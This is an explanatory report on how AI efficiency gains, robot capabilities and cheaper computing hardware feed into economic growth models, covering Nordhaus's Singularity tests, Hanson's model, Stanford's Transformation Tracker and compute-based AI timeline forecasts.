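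As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, learning algorithms 5-fold, other software optimisations 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. He chose these factors so that they multiply to 600, so the match shows only that his account is possible.

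One commenter objected that the Gundlach experiments tested six of more than 40 innovations, and listed many from recent Chinese models. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the study stops in mid-2023, so the newer methods were outside its scope. Byrnes first estimated the gain beyond the transformer and Chinchilla at three- to fivefold, then raised the estimate to tenfold after comments like these.

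Another reader questioned whether the eight-month figure is an artefact. The data include many models from after 2018, with different dates and different amounts of compute, so if later models were no better at the same compute, the statistical fit should show no progress. That is right in principle, but newer models also tend to be larger, which the reader conceded makes the results very noisy. Ho, whose own estimate is in question, largely accepts the original criticism and now thinks almost all the existing estimates were misleading.

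### If compute growth slows

Modellers can safely extrapolate a measured rate of efficiency growth only while training compute keeps growing about as fast as it did when the rate was measured. Suppose efficiency grew threefold a year while compute grew fivefold, and half of the efficiency growth, on a logarithmic scale, depended on the growth in compute. The half comes from Forethought's comparison of 155-fold with 21,400-fold. The table shows the effect of slower compute growth under these assumptions. The 2.2-fold rate is Nesov's forecast for 2028–2031, and the 1.49-fold rate is what better chips alone would provide if spending stopped rising.

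| Yearly growth in training compute | Efficiency growth if half depends on compute | Effective compute growth if half depends on compute | Effective compute growth if the two are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 15 | 15 |
| 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 1.49 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

With no growth in compute at all, efficiency would rise 243-fold in ten years instead of 59,000-fold.

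Even 1.7-fold a year may be too high for pre-training, because most of the 155-fold gain at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers, which developers can't repeat. The rate may be too low if better data and post-training keep improving models without larger runs. Forethought adds that developers who reach very large scales may find methods that only help at those scales, so past rates are a weak guide in both directions. With less compute, researchers would also run fewer and smaller experiments, which would make new methods harder to find.

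The scaling curves of today's transformers already include their growing advantage over LSTMs, so a modeller who predicts abilities from those curves should not add it again.

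## Do robots improve at the same pace?

The training compute of robot models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, almost as fast as that of frontier models, but from a much lower level. Models of economic growth need to treat robots separately because language models can write, calculate and plan on their own but need a machine to lay bricks or change bed sheets. The software that controls robots improved suddenly in autumn 2026, when general-purpose language models turned out to be good at controlling them, but the machines themselves change much more slowly.

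### The compute behind robot models

Epoch AI compared the training compute of robot manipulation models, which handle objects with robot arms and hands, with that of AI models in general. It found 26 manipulation models from 2018 to mid-2025 that researchers had tested on a physical robot and whose training compute it could estimate. It fitted one trend to the 14 that ranked among the top five manipulation models by training compute when released, and another to the models that ranked in the top five among AI models of any kind. In August 2025, the manipulation trend was at about 1% of the overall trend. The gap between individual models can be larger. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 0.1% of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶.

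The trend line for robot models' training compute rises from 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in January 2018 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, or 4.5-fold a year. The frontier line rises 4.9-fold a year over the same period, so the gap between them widened from 44-fold to 96-fold. But the robot slope is uncertain because it is based on 14 scattered models. Lines drawn from corner to corner of Epoch AI's 90% band would rise between 2.7-fold and 7.7-fold a year.

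Most of the compute for several of the leading robot models also went into training a language model. Epoch AI counts all the compute ever used to train any network whose parameters affect what the robot does. PaLM-SayCan, a Google system from 2022, used the already trained language model PaLM as a component, and Epoch AI lists both at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No later robot model in the sample used more compute.

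Training on robot tasks alone takes far less compute. Among ten models that Epoch AI examined, GR00T-N1.5 used the most, about 10²³ FLOP. Training OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, which didn't use a language model, took 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That implies growth of only 2.3-fold a year, though the estimate rests on just these two models.

Epoch AI counts a frontier language model that controls a robot arm as a robot model, and includes all of its training compute. The 2025 gap in training compute between robot models and frontier models therefore closes as soon as someone connects a frontier model to a robot arm, even if nobody trains a larger model for robots.

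### Why robots lack data

A lack of compute doesn't seem to have held robot models back. Many of the best come from companies that also train much larger frontier models, and the Colossus 2 data centre, running at 40% of its peak speed, could perform 10²³ operations in under three minutes. Epoch AI concluded from public talks and correspondence with roboticists that a shortage of data is a key constraint, and thinks hardware limits may also play a role.

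Developers of language models can collect text that people have already written, but a video of someone cooking doesn't record the commands that would make a robot do the same. Much robot data therefore comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, point out that this yields less than 24 hours of data per robot per day, and that each hour of data takes an hour of human work. Simulators can produce data as fast as computers allow, but robots trained in them often struggle in the real world, partly because friction and contact are hard to simulate.

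*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) pooled 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, totaling 6,692 hours of recorded actions. One robot working around the clock would produce that much in about nine months. By comparison, an earlier version of the video model it builds on was trained on over a million hours of internet video.

They used the data to train world models, which predict how a scene will change after a given action, so that a robot can compare plans before it moves. The models had 22 million to 8 billion parameters and took up to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. Their prediction error followed

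L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is training compute and E is the floor, as in the scaling laws for language models. Unlike in those laws, the exponent itself changes as compute grows. The researchers fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the two larger models two to three times as accurately as an ordinary power law.

With the constants fitted to a real robot arm, the error is roughly 30% above its floor at 10²⁰ FLOP and only 2% to 3% above it at 9.5 × 10²². Beyond that point, more compute alone would barely help, and the researchers expect further progress to require a larger and more varied dataset.

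In simulation, the training compute needed was about 10²⁰ FLOP for moving the gripper to a target, 3 × 10²⁰ for moving it while holding an object, 10²¹ for reaching around an obstacle, and 10²² for pushing an object to a target. By 2019, frontier models had been trained with more compute than any of these skills required. On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them correctly in 27%.

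Robots seem to learn quickly from the data they get. Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 papers, 13% of which tested the effect of scale, and found that robots' performance improved faster with scale than that of language models. They cite Lin and colleagues, who found that error falls with the number of different objects and environments in the training data, with exponents between −0.446 and −0.844. At those rates, ten times as many objects and environments would cut the error by 64% to 86%. An early scaling study found that training on ten times as much text cuts a language model's loss by about 20%.

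The comparison is loose, because task performance and prediction loss are different measures. Sartor and Thompson also accepted studies with only three data points. A power law with a floor has three free constants, so it can fit almost any three points. Only one of the papers varied compute.

### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. They looked only at robots that act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots because they repeat programmed movements.

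| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility; navigating underwater |
| Pilot use | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
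| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots did well where the surroundings were controlled or small errors were harmless. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Rivière and Denain say the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places. One company's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported 95% on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot could also open a lockbox and a door with a key, but the company didn't show it opening any other locks.

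Some of these limits may be easier to overcome than experts expected. The designer of a set of test tasks for humanoids told Scientific American that he had thought turning a key would require a sense of force (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*). Physical Intelligence did it with cameras and more demonstrations.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind moved one manipulation task into working car plants using Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls the company's most capable model of its type. Humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), they succeeded 96% of the time (one failure in 25), but Google didn't disclose the number of attempts, the duration or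 the pace of work. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain put the success rate of warehouse robots above 99%, and possibly at 99.9% (one failure in 1,000).

In the laboratory, Gemini Robotics 2.5's success rate also rose, from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% at sweeping debris into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Speed rose by only 20% to 30%.

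### Language models take the controls

In July 2026, general-purpose language models were still poor at moving robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them at steering a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, and the best succeeded in 5.5% of attempts. The models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. But this combination usually did worse than the vision-language-action model alone.

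Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was unusually good at 3D modelling. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five attempts it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

Models also improved sharply in systematic tests. The robotics company XDOF has models control real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model was the first to unfold a T-shirt, after other models had failed 143 times.

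Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a similar test with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times, kept only its own notes and code, and was then tested in ten new scenes per task with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. This is some evidence, though only in simulation, of the transfer that most robots lacked in February.

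Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into an index based on a robot model's odds of beating π0, an older model from Physical Intelligence. The leader's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. A ninefold rise would take a model from winning 50% of the time to winning 90%. Language models now hold the top two places. Playground calculates that at this pace the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Three months and a few releases are little evidence for that projection, and Playground notes that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

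Language models are still weaker than the best dedicated robot model at some physical skills. In a simulated contest in October, four leading language models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to the best robot model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One language model recognised a pot but lifted it properly only after the testers told it to hold the handles. The language models were also slow, averaging 32.5 minutes per run in one set of instruction-following tests.

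Balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second. Berman and colleagues found that language models produced 0.2 to 0.4, and they had to pause the simulator while the models worked, which is impossible with a real robot. In practice, a faster, specialised controller handles balance, and only higher-level decisions depend on the language model's speed.

### Will frontier models carry robotics with them?

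The case against robots improving at the same pace rests on how developers built them until recently. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, said that "language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way", in an article quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, the blogger ameliakmichael argued more narrowly that a better language model did little for a robot. Developers already used language models to interpret commands and recognise objects, but small, older ones were good enough. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, used one with 3 billion parameters. The hard part was movement, and learning to move required robot data.

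The same post lists ways frontier models could get around the data shortage. They could control robots themselves, build much more realistic simulators, extract usable actions from existing video or invent better training methods. Robotics could then advance faster than its scaling laws predict. But ameliakmichael thought robots might still need data that only slow teleoperation can provide, and noted that AI coding agents hadn't yet sped up robotics dramatically.

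The autumn tests support the case for spillover, at least for control. GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled the success rate on real robot arms in two months, much faster than anyone could have collected new teleoperation data. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, argues that AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot, as they already can with digital tools. It identifies slow responses and lower reliability as the current limits and predicts that developers will overcome both. Reliability is the bigger obstacle for employers, since a success rate of 41% or 61% is far below what a factory needs.

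### Bodies change more slowly

Even perfect control software is of no use without robots, and sales of warehouse robots are growing much more slowly than spending on AI chips. Rivière and Denain put the market for industrial robots at about $40 billion a year. They put the market for warehouse robots at $10–15 billion and its growth at 15% to 20% a year, a rate that would increase yearly sales four- to sixfold in ten years. For AI chips, the computing capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, so spending grows about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow more than 170-fold in ten years.

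A Unitree G1 humanoid costs $13,500, 1X's household robot Neo $20,000 and a Figure 03 humanoid $130,000, while Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Prices sometimes fall sharply, as when one company offered an underwater robot for $45,000 when competitors' sold for over $1 million. But motors, joints and batteries don't get cheaper just because chips do, and the best four-legged robots still run for only two hours on a charge.

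Better software can nevertheless make an existing robot much cheaper to use. Suppose a $130,000 humanoid lasts five years, works 20 hours a day and takes four times as long as a person to do a task, as Figure's robot did when sorting packages. It would do the equivalent of 9,125 hours of human work over its life, at a cost of $14 an hour before power, repairs and supervision. If new software brought it up to human speed, that cost would fall to under $4 an hour.

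### When hands are scarce

Suppose output depends equally on thinking work, X, and manual work, M:

Y = [½X^r + ½M^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

If AI multiplies thinking work by 1,000 and manual work stays the same, the effect on output depends on how easily one can replace the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. With σ = 1.25, output rises 96-fold. With σ = 0.5, output less than doubles, however much thinking work AI adds, and manual work earns 99.9% of all income. Doubling manual work as well would then double output again.

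Substitution is difficult within a single product, since better drawings don't replace bricklayers, but it is easier across the economy, because people can buy more software and fewer houses. The shortage of manual labor also varies by industry. Rivière and Denain describe a view that simple machines already do most of the repetitive handling in factories, so more dexterous robots would add little there. Construction is different because its sites change constantly and the US lacks hundreds of thousands of skilled workers.

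A modeller who applies the growth rate of frontier AI to all machine input assumes that manual work becomes abundant as fast as mental work. The amount of manual work machines can do is the number of robots multiplied by how much each can do. A software update can make every compatible robot more capable within days, but additional robots have to be built in factories. Factory output of robots will probably keep growing at ordinary industrial rates unless robots take over most of the work of building robots.

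## What happens in a growth model driven by computing hardware?

Better computers make growth accelerate without limit in Nordhaus's model, but only if machines can replace people easily enough. The model doesn't separate thinking work from manual work. It has two inputs, labour (L) and information capital (K), and counts every other input as labour. Each unit of capital does more every year, because its productivity, B, grows at a constant rate h. The economy saves a fixed fraction s of its output and invests it, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year:

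Y = F(BK, L)

yearly change in K = sY − δK.

If the capital share is α, output grows at the rate

g = α × (h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α) × n,

where n is the growth rate of labour. Capital contributes to growth both because machines improve (h) and because there are more of them (sY/K − δ).

The long-run result depends on how the capital share, α, changes, which depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ = 1, α stays constant, and output and capital end up growing at the same rate, n + αh/(1 − α). With a constant workforce (n = 0), a capital share of one third and h = 10%, that rate is 5% a year.

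If σ is below 1, α falls towards zero as machine input grows, growth falls towards n, and income per person eventually stops rising.

If σ is above 1, α rises towards 1. Labour then barely matters, output is proportional to BK, and growth approaches

g = h + s × (Y/K) − δ.

But output per unit of capital, Y/K, grows at the rate h. The economy saves a fixed fraction of its output, so the capital stock grows faster every year, and the growth rate has no upper limit. If the economy only replaced worn-out machines, growth would level off at h.

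Growth could also speed up if consumers spent more on the goods that improve fastest, but it could then rise only to the rate of the fastest industry. US data show little sign of such a shift in spending. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories since 1929 and found that those with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending.

Growth can also accelerate with σ = 1 if automation raises the capital share, α, directly. In a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, income per person grows at the rate of technical progress divided by 1 − α. With progress of 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when α is one third and 5% when it is 80%. This is hard to reconcile with US history, because growth and the capital share were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century even though people have been automating work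 since the industrial revolution.

### Seventy years to take-off

Nordhaus simulated his model with a constant workforce, h = 10% and σ = 1.25, and found that growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. The table reproduces this timing. It assumes that the economy saves 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year, and starts with a capital share of one third and a capital stock worth three years of output. Growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 47% means that output rises by a factor of 1.6 in a year.

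| Year | Capital share | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4% |
| 20 | 46% | 7% |
| 40 | 63% | 13% |
| 50 | 73% | 18% |
| 60 | 82% | 28% |
| 70 | 91% | 47% |

For the first few decades, the model economy would look as if it were in an ordinary boom. Wages rise quickly, even though workers' share of income falls towards zero. In Nordhaus's own simulation, wage growth reaches 200% a year in year 80.

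The assumed 10% is far below the improvement in computing implied by his cost series, which is 1.53-fold a year, or a logarithmic rate of 43%. But it is close to his figure for the yearly fall in the price of information-processing equipment relative to other consumption. That price covers whole machines, which get cheaper much more slowly than calculations do.

### The same model with other trends

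Nordhaus defines the Singularity as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reaches when the capital share is about 80%. How long that takes depends almost entirely on which trend is used for B.

When σ = 1.25, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (BK/L)^0.2. Raising the capital share from one third to 80% increases this ratio eightfold, from 0.5 to 4, so machine input per worker (BK/L) must grow by a factor of 8⁵, or about 33,000. If the number of machines and workers stays fixed, the years needed equal 10.4, the natural logarithm of that factor, divided by the annual logarithmic growth rate of B.

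| Trend used for B | Yearly factor | Logarithmic rate | Years to an 80% capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU performance per dollar, 2015–2022 | 1.03 | 3% | 352 |
| Nordhaus's assumption | 1.11 | 10% | 104 |
| GPU performance per dollar, 2015–2022 | 1.21 | 19% | 55 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 40% | 26 |
| Computing per dollar, 1940–2014 | 1.53 | 43% | 24 |
| Frontier training compute, since 2020 | 5 | 161% | 6.5 |

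In an economy that also accumulates capital, the 104 years fall to 57 and the 26 years to 17, given the saving and depreciation rates used above.

The last row is a mistake because most of the growth in training compute comes from spending, which the model already counts in K. Without the growth in spending, the yearly factor is 1.43, and reaching an 80% capital share takes 29 years instead of 6.5.

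Even the rate of improvement for AI chips is too fast to apply to all capital. With a capital share of one third, a 40% improvement in all capital would add 13 percentage points to growth in the first year. Growth hasn't risen that much because most capital consists of buildings, vehicles and other things that improve more slowly than chips. According to Nordhaus, information-processing equipment made up 3.7% of US private fixed assets in 2012, and software made up 1.6%.

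A modeller could instead apply the fast rate to computing alone and count everything else as the slow input, as the definitions in Nordhaus's model imply, but the starting share would then be much smaller than a third. If computing begins with 2% of income, the ratio of its income to all other income must rise 196-fold for its share to reach 80%. That takes 26.4 logarithmic units instead of 10.4, or 66 years at the AI chip rate, again without accumulation. The choice of starting share matters about as much as the choice between GPUs and AI chips.

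### Nordhaus's six tests

The model also predicts what economists should see as a Singularity approaches. Nordhaus turned these predictions into six tests and applied them to US data. The results below come from the 2017 version of his paper; the journal version appeared in 2021.

| Test | What he found | Result | Time to Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is σ between capital and labour above 1? | Estimates on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous | None given |
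| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None given |
| Is the capital share rising? | Up 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 100 years, give or take 20 |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The ratio fell 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative | None given |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but slowly | Positive | Over 100 years |
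| Is hidden progress in computing showing up in other industries' productivity? | Only computers and electronics stand out | Negative | None given |

He concluded that the Singularity is not near. The productivity evidence is strong for the period it covers, but several other tests are weaker than they appear in the table.

The elasticity, σ, determines whether growth takes off at all, but its value is uncertain. The studies Nordhaus reviews include an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing and one of about 1.25 from global data. His own estimate for US business since 1948 is 1.08 if he assumes technology has not steadily favoured one input over the other. Allowing for such a trend lowers the estimate to 0.66, or to 0.75 after a correction for errors that persist from year to year, and 0.75 is not significantly different from 1. The growth model assumes that machines steadily improve relative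 to workers, so the estimates with a trend fit it better. If those estimates are right, better computers alone would never cause a take-off.

For information capital, he divides the change in each asset's share of the capital stock by the change in its relative price. The result for information-processing equipment is 1.57 for 1929–2015 but only 0.71 for 2000–2015. For software, it is 1.25 since 2000. So after 2000, businesses responded to cheaper software by putting a larger share of their capital into it, but didn't do the same for cheaper hardware.

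If the model is right and has already begun to describe the economy, the estimate of a century is too long, because Nordhaus extends the rise in the capital share in a straight line, whereas the model predicts that the rise will speed up. In the simulation above, the share grows by 0.57 percentage points a year in the first decade. At that rate it would reach 80% in about year 82, but in the simulation it does so in year 57.

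The 80% mark isn't universal either. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI that takes over a growing share of cognitive work. In its extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, leaving 55% for capital. At that capital share, growth in the simulation above is only about 10%. The scenario illustrates what very fast automation would do and is not a forecast, but it shows that growth could take off well before the capital share looks extreme.

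The test of capital relative to output is hard to interpret. If capital is measured by the number of machines, it falls relative to output in the simulation because each machine produces more. If it is adjusted for quality, as Nordhaus measures it, it grows about 8% a year faster than output for the first 30 years, and then the gap in growth rates narrows. The ratio doesn't accelerate for long in the model by either measure.

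The last test addresses the common objection that official statistics miss much of the benefit of computers. Nordhaus reasons that if businesses were getting far better computers than the statistics show, industries that use them, such as airlines, would have unexplained productivity growth. He found no broad acceleration in it. Consumer spending on computing, about 2.5% of GDP, could still hide some progress. He calculates that underestimating productivity growth in this category by 10% a year would lower measured growth by 0.025% a year. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, a quarter of the productivity growth he reports for 2000–2014. He considers 10% an upper bound, and even an error that large could hide an acceleration only if the error were growing.

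Commenters in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected more generally that the tests use a fairly short stretch of data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology changes. One commenter still took the weak productivity growth as evidence against an early Singularity, but would have put the chance of one by 2100 below 50% rather than near zero. Past data also can't reveal a threshold that machines haven't crossed yet. If computers become able to do a new class of work, σ can change, and an estimate based on decades of spreadsheets and databases will be out of date.

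### Stanford's tracker

Nordhaus wanted his tests to serve as a running scoreboard, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched one in June 2026 as part of a set of AI indicators. The Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker, follows 12 US series. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It drops the others because, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), timely estimates of σ are hard to maintain, unrecorded productivity growth has no regular data source, and the ratio of capital to output could move either way.

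The lab added growth in output, labour productivity, energy use and electricity generation. It also added real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer and so see less reason to save. Nordhaus's equations imply that a Singularity would raise interest rates, although he writes that it would drive them to zero. The gross return on a unit of capital is αY/K, and both α and Y/K rise.

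Two further series measure the capital share across a product's whole supply chain. This is the portion of each dollar spent on the product that goes to owners of capital after every supplier has paid its workers. If the share reached 100%, machines could make the product, and all the machines in its supply chain, without human labour.

To rate a series, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for deviations that last several years. It then simulates thousands of possible later paths.

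These paths stay around the trend's 2010 level instead of continuing to climb. The lab calls the evidence for a transformation strong if the latest one-year average is higher than 95% of the simulated values, and mild if it is higher than 80% to 95% of them. An average in the bottom 20% counts as evidence against a transformation.

| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
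| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; both supply-chain capital shares |
| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. A month earlier, its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven series neutral, three mild and two strong, based on readings for May. That count differs from the later one because of the real interest rate, which the lab rated neutral when it launched the tracker.

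Both strong ratings are for series that have continued to rise as they did before. The lab deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence, which is why it holds the comparison at its 2010 level. This makes sense for judging whether the economy is moving in the direction the model predicts, but it can't show that AI has changed anything. Even if none of the 12 series had really moved since 2010, about 2.4 on average would still be rated mild or strong by chance.

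The neutral rating for labour productivity may be the first to change. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). He thinks businesses are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI, but says several more periods of growth are needed to confirm a trend. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and attributes the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

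### Hanson's model

An older model gives hardware an even more direct role. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001, asks what happens once computers can do human jobs outright. With his example numbers, the production function is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.50 × M^0.02,

where M is ordinary computers, which help people work, and K is all other capital. L is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson chose this to keep his growth estimates conservative.

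Investors buy ordinary capital until it grows as fast as output. They buy computers faster than that, at the growth rate of output plus p, the rate at which computers get cheaper. While intelligent machines cost too much to use, steady growth is

g = (growth of A + 0.25 × population growth + 0.02 × p) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.02).

Hanson assumes that A grows 1% a year, population grows 1.5% and computer prices halve every two years, so p is 35%. Growth is then 4.3% a year.

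Once intelligent machines are cheap enough to compete with people, investors add them as fast as they add other computers. Labour's exponent of 0.25 joins the 0.02 for computers, and human population growth no longer matters:

g = (growth of A + 0.27 × p) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.27).

Growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. About 90% of the numerator now comes from falling computer prices, so growth is close to the rate at which computing improves. Growth would be 51% with the recent 40% rate for AI chips, but only 8% with the 3% rate for CPUs since 2015.

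Hanson's model does not need to assume that σ between capital and labour is above 1 for growth to accelerate, because intelligent machines are perfect substitutes for workers from the start, though they cost too much at first. Perfect substitution also reverses the outcome for wages. In Nordhaus's simulation, workers remain useful and their pay rises sharply, while Hanson's workers compete with machines that get cheaper every year, so their wages eventually fall about as fast as computer prices. People could still get richer if they own enough of the capital. Nordhaus finds a similar fall in wages when he assumes that computers perfectly replace unskilled workers.

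The results are fairly robust to some obvious changes. If jobs that only people can do keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of 18. If computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage, the transition can still be quick. In one example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th, and computers go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

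The model is much more sensitive to the source of technical progress. When Hanson lets technology improve with production experience, moving just 0.01 of labour's 0.25 exponent to machines is enough to make growth accelerate without limit.

Hardware prices alone don't determine when the transition begins, since a cheap computer can't replace a worker without suitable software. Hanson cites his own extrapolation of world economic history, in which he estimated, with large uncertainty, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Computing kept getting cheaper, but the economy did not start growing that fast.

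In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show how the price of hardware could set a threshold for rapid growth instead of a growth rate. In one of their models, the economy invests in AI workers and ordinary capital, with no technical progress. Output grows more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that hardware with this speed cost about $15,000. To grow this fast at that price, the economy would need a saving rate of at least 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country.

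If hardware prices fell by a factor of 1.49 each year for three years, the cost would drop to about $4,500 and the required saving rate to 9%. Meeting the condition also requires software that can match a worker using no more computation than a brain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Regulation could prevent this, as could shortages of inputs that are hard to expand quickly, such as land and energy.

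The models predict the same direction of change. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews this literature and finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income, even without automating research.

### Is hardware the right trend to track?

Hardware has the best data of the trends a modeller could choose. Nordhaus's series goes back to 1850. The record for frontier training depends on estimates for models whose developers disclose little, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ by more than tenfold. Chips also have prices, and growth accounting weights each input by what buyers pay for it, so an economist can combine chips with trucks and buildings in one measure of capital. Price-performance measures what one dollar buys, so it doesn't rise merely because a company spends more.

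But different kinds of hardware follow different trends. The same model reaches an 80% capital share in 352 years at the recent rate for CPUs, and in 26 years at the recent rate for AI chips. Hardware prices can also rise, as Carollo and colleagues find for memory chips.

Cheaper computing has also been a poor predictor of growth. Computing per dollar rose about 1.5-fold a year for more than seven decades, while US productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and then slowed. Supporters of the hardware view can reply that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter, or that they could not yet do enough of what people do. Anyone who gives the second reply accepts that modellers also need to know what computers can do.

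A chip's price-performance is the same whether it runs a model from 2020 or one from 2026, so the measure leaves out improvements in the models themselves. The success rate of OpenAI's models with real robot arms doubled in two months. At its recent rate of growth, AI chip performance per dollar would have risen about 7% in that time.

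## What happens in a growth model driven by frontier AI training?

In another family of growth models, the compute used in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the total stock of compute determines how much of that work it does. For example, if a new AI model can prepare tax returns, its developer pays to train it once and can then run any number of copies. Each return still takes some inference, so the number of returns depends on how many chips are available.

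### From biological anchors to GATE

Forecasts based on compute go back at least to 1976, when the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain's visual cortex was 1.6 million times as powerful as the computers then used for vision. At the pace of Moore's law, that gap would take about 40 years to close, and computers did become good at recognising images around that time.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar forecast for AI as a whole in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She used "biological anchors", such as the computation done by a human brain or by evolution, to estimate the compute needed to train an AI that transforms the economy. She also estimated how fast algorithms would improve and counted the gains as extra compute. Her median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

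The result depends heavily on the anchor. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Grok 4's training took 500 times as much and did not produce a machine that can do every job, so present methods need more computation than that. Later modellers took a central figure of about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP from her report, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

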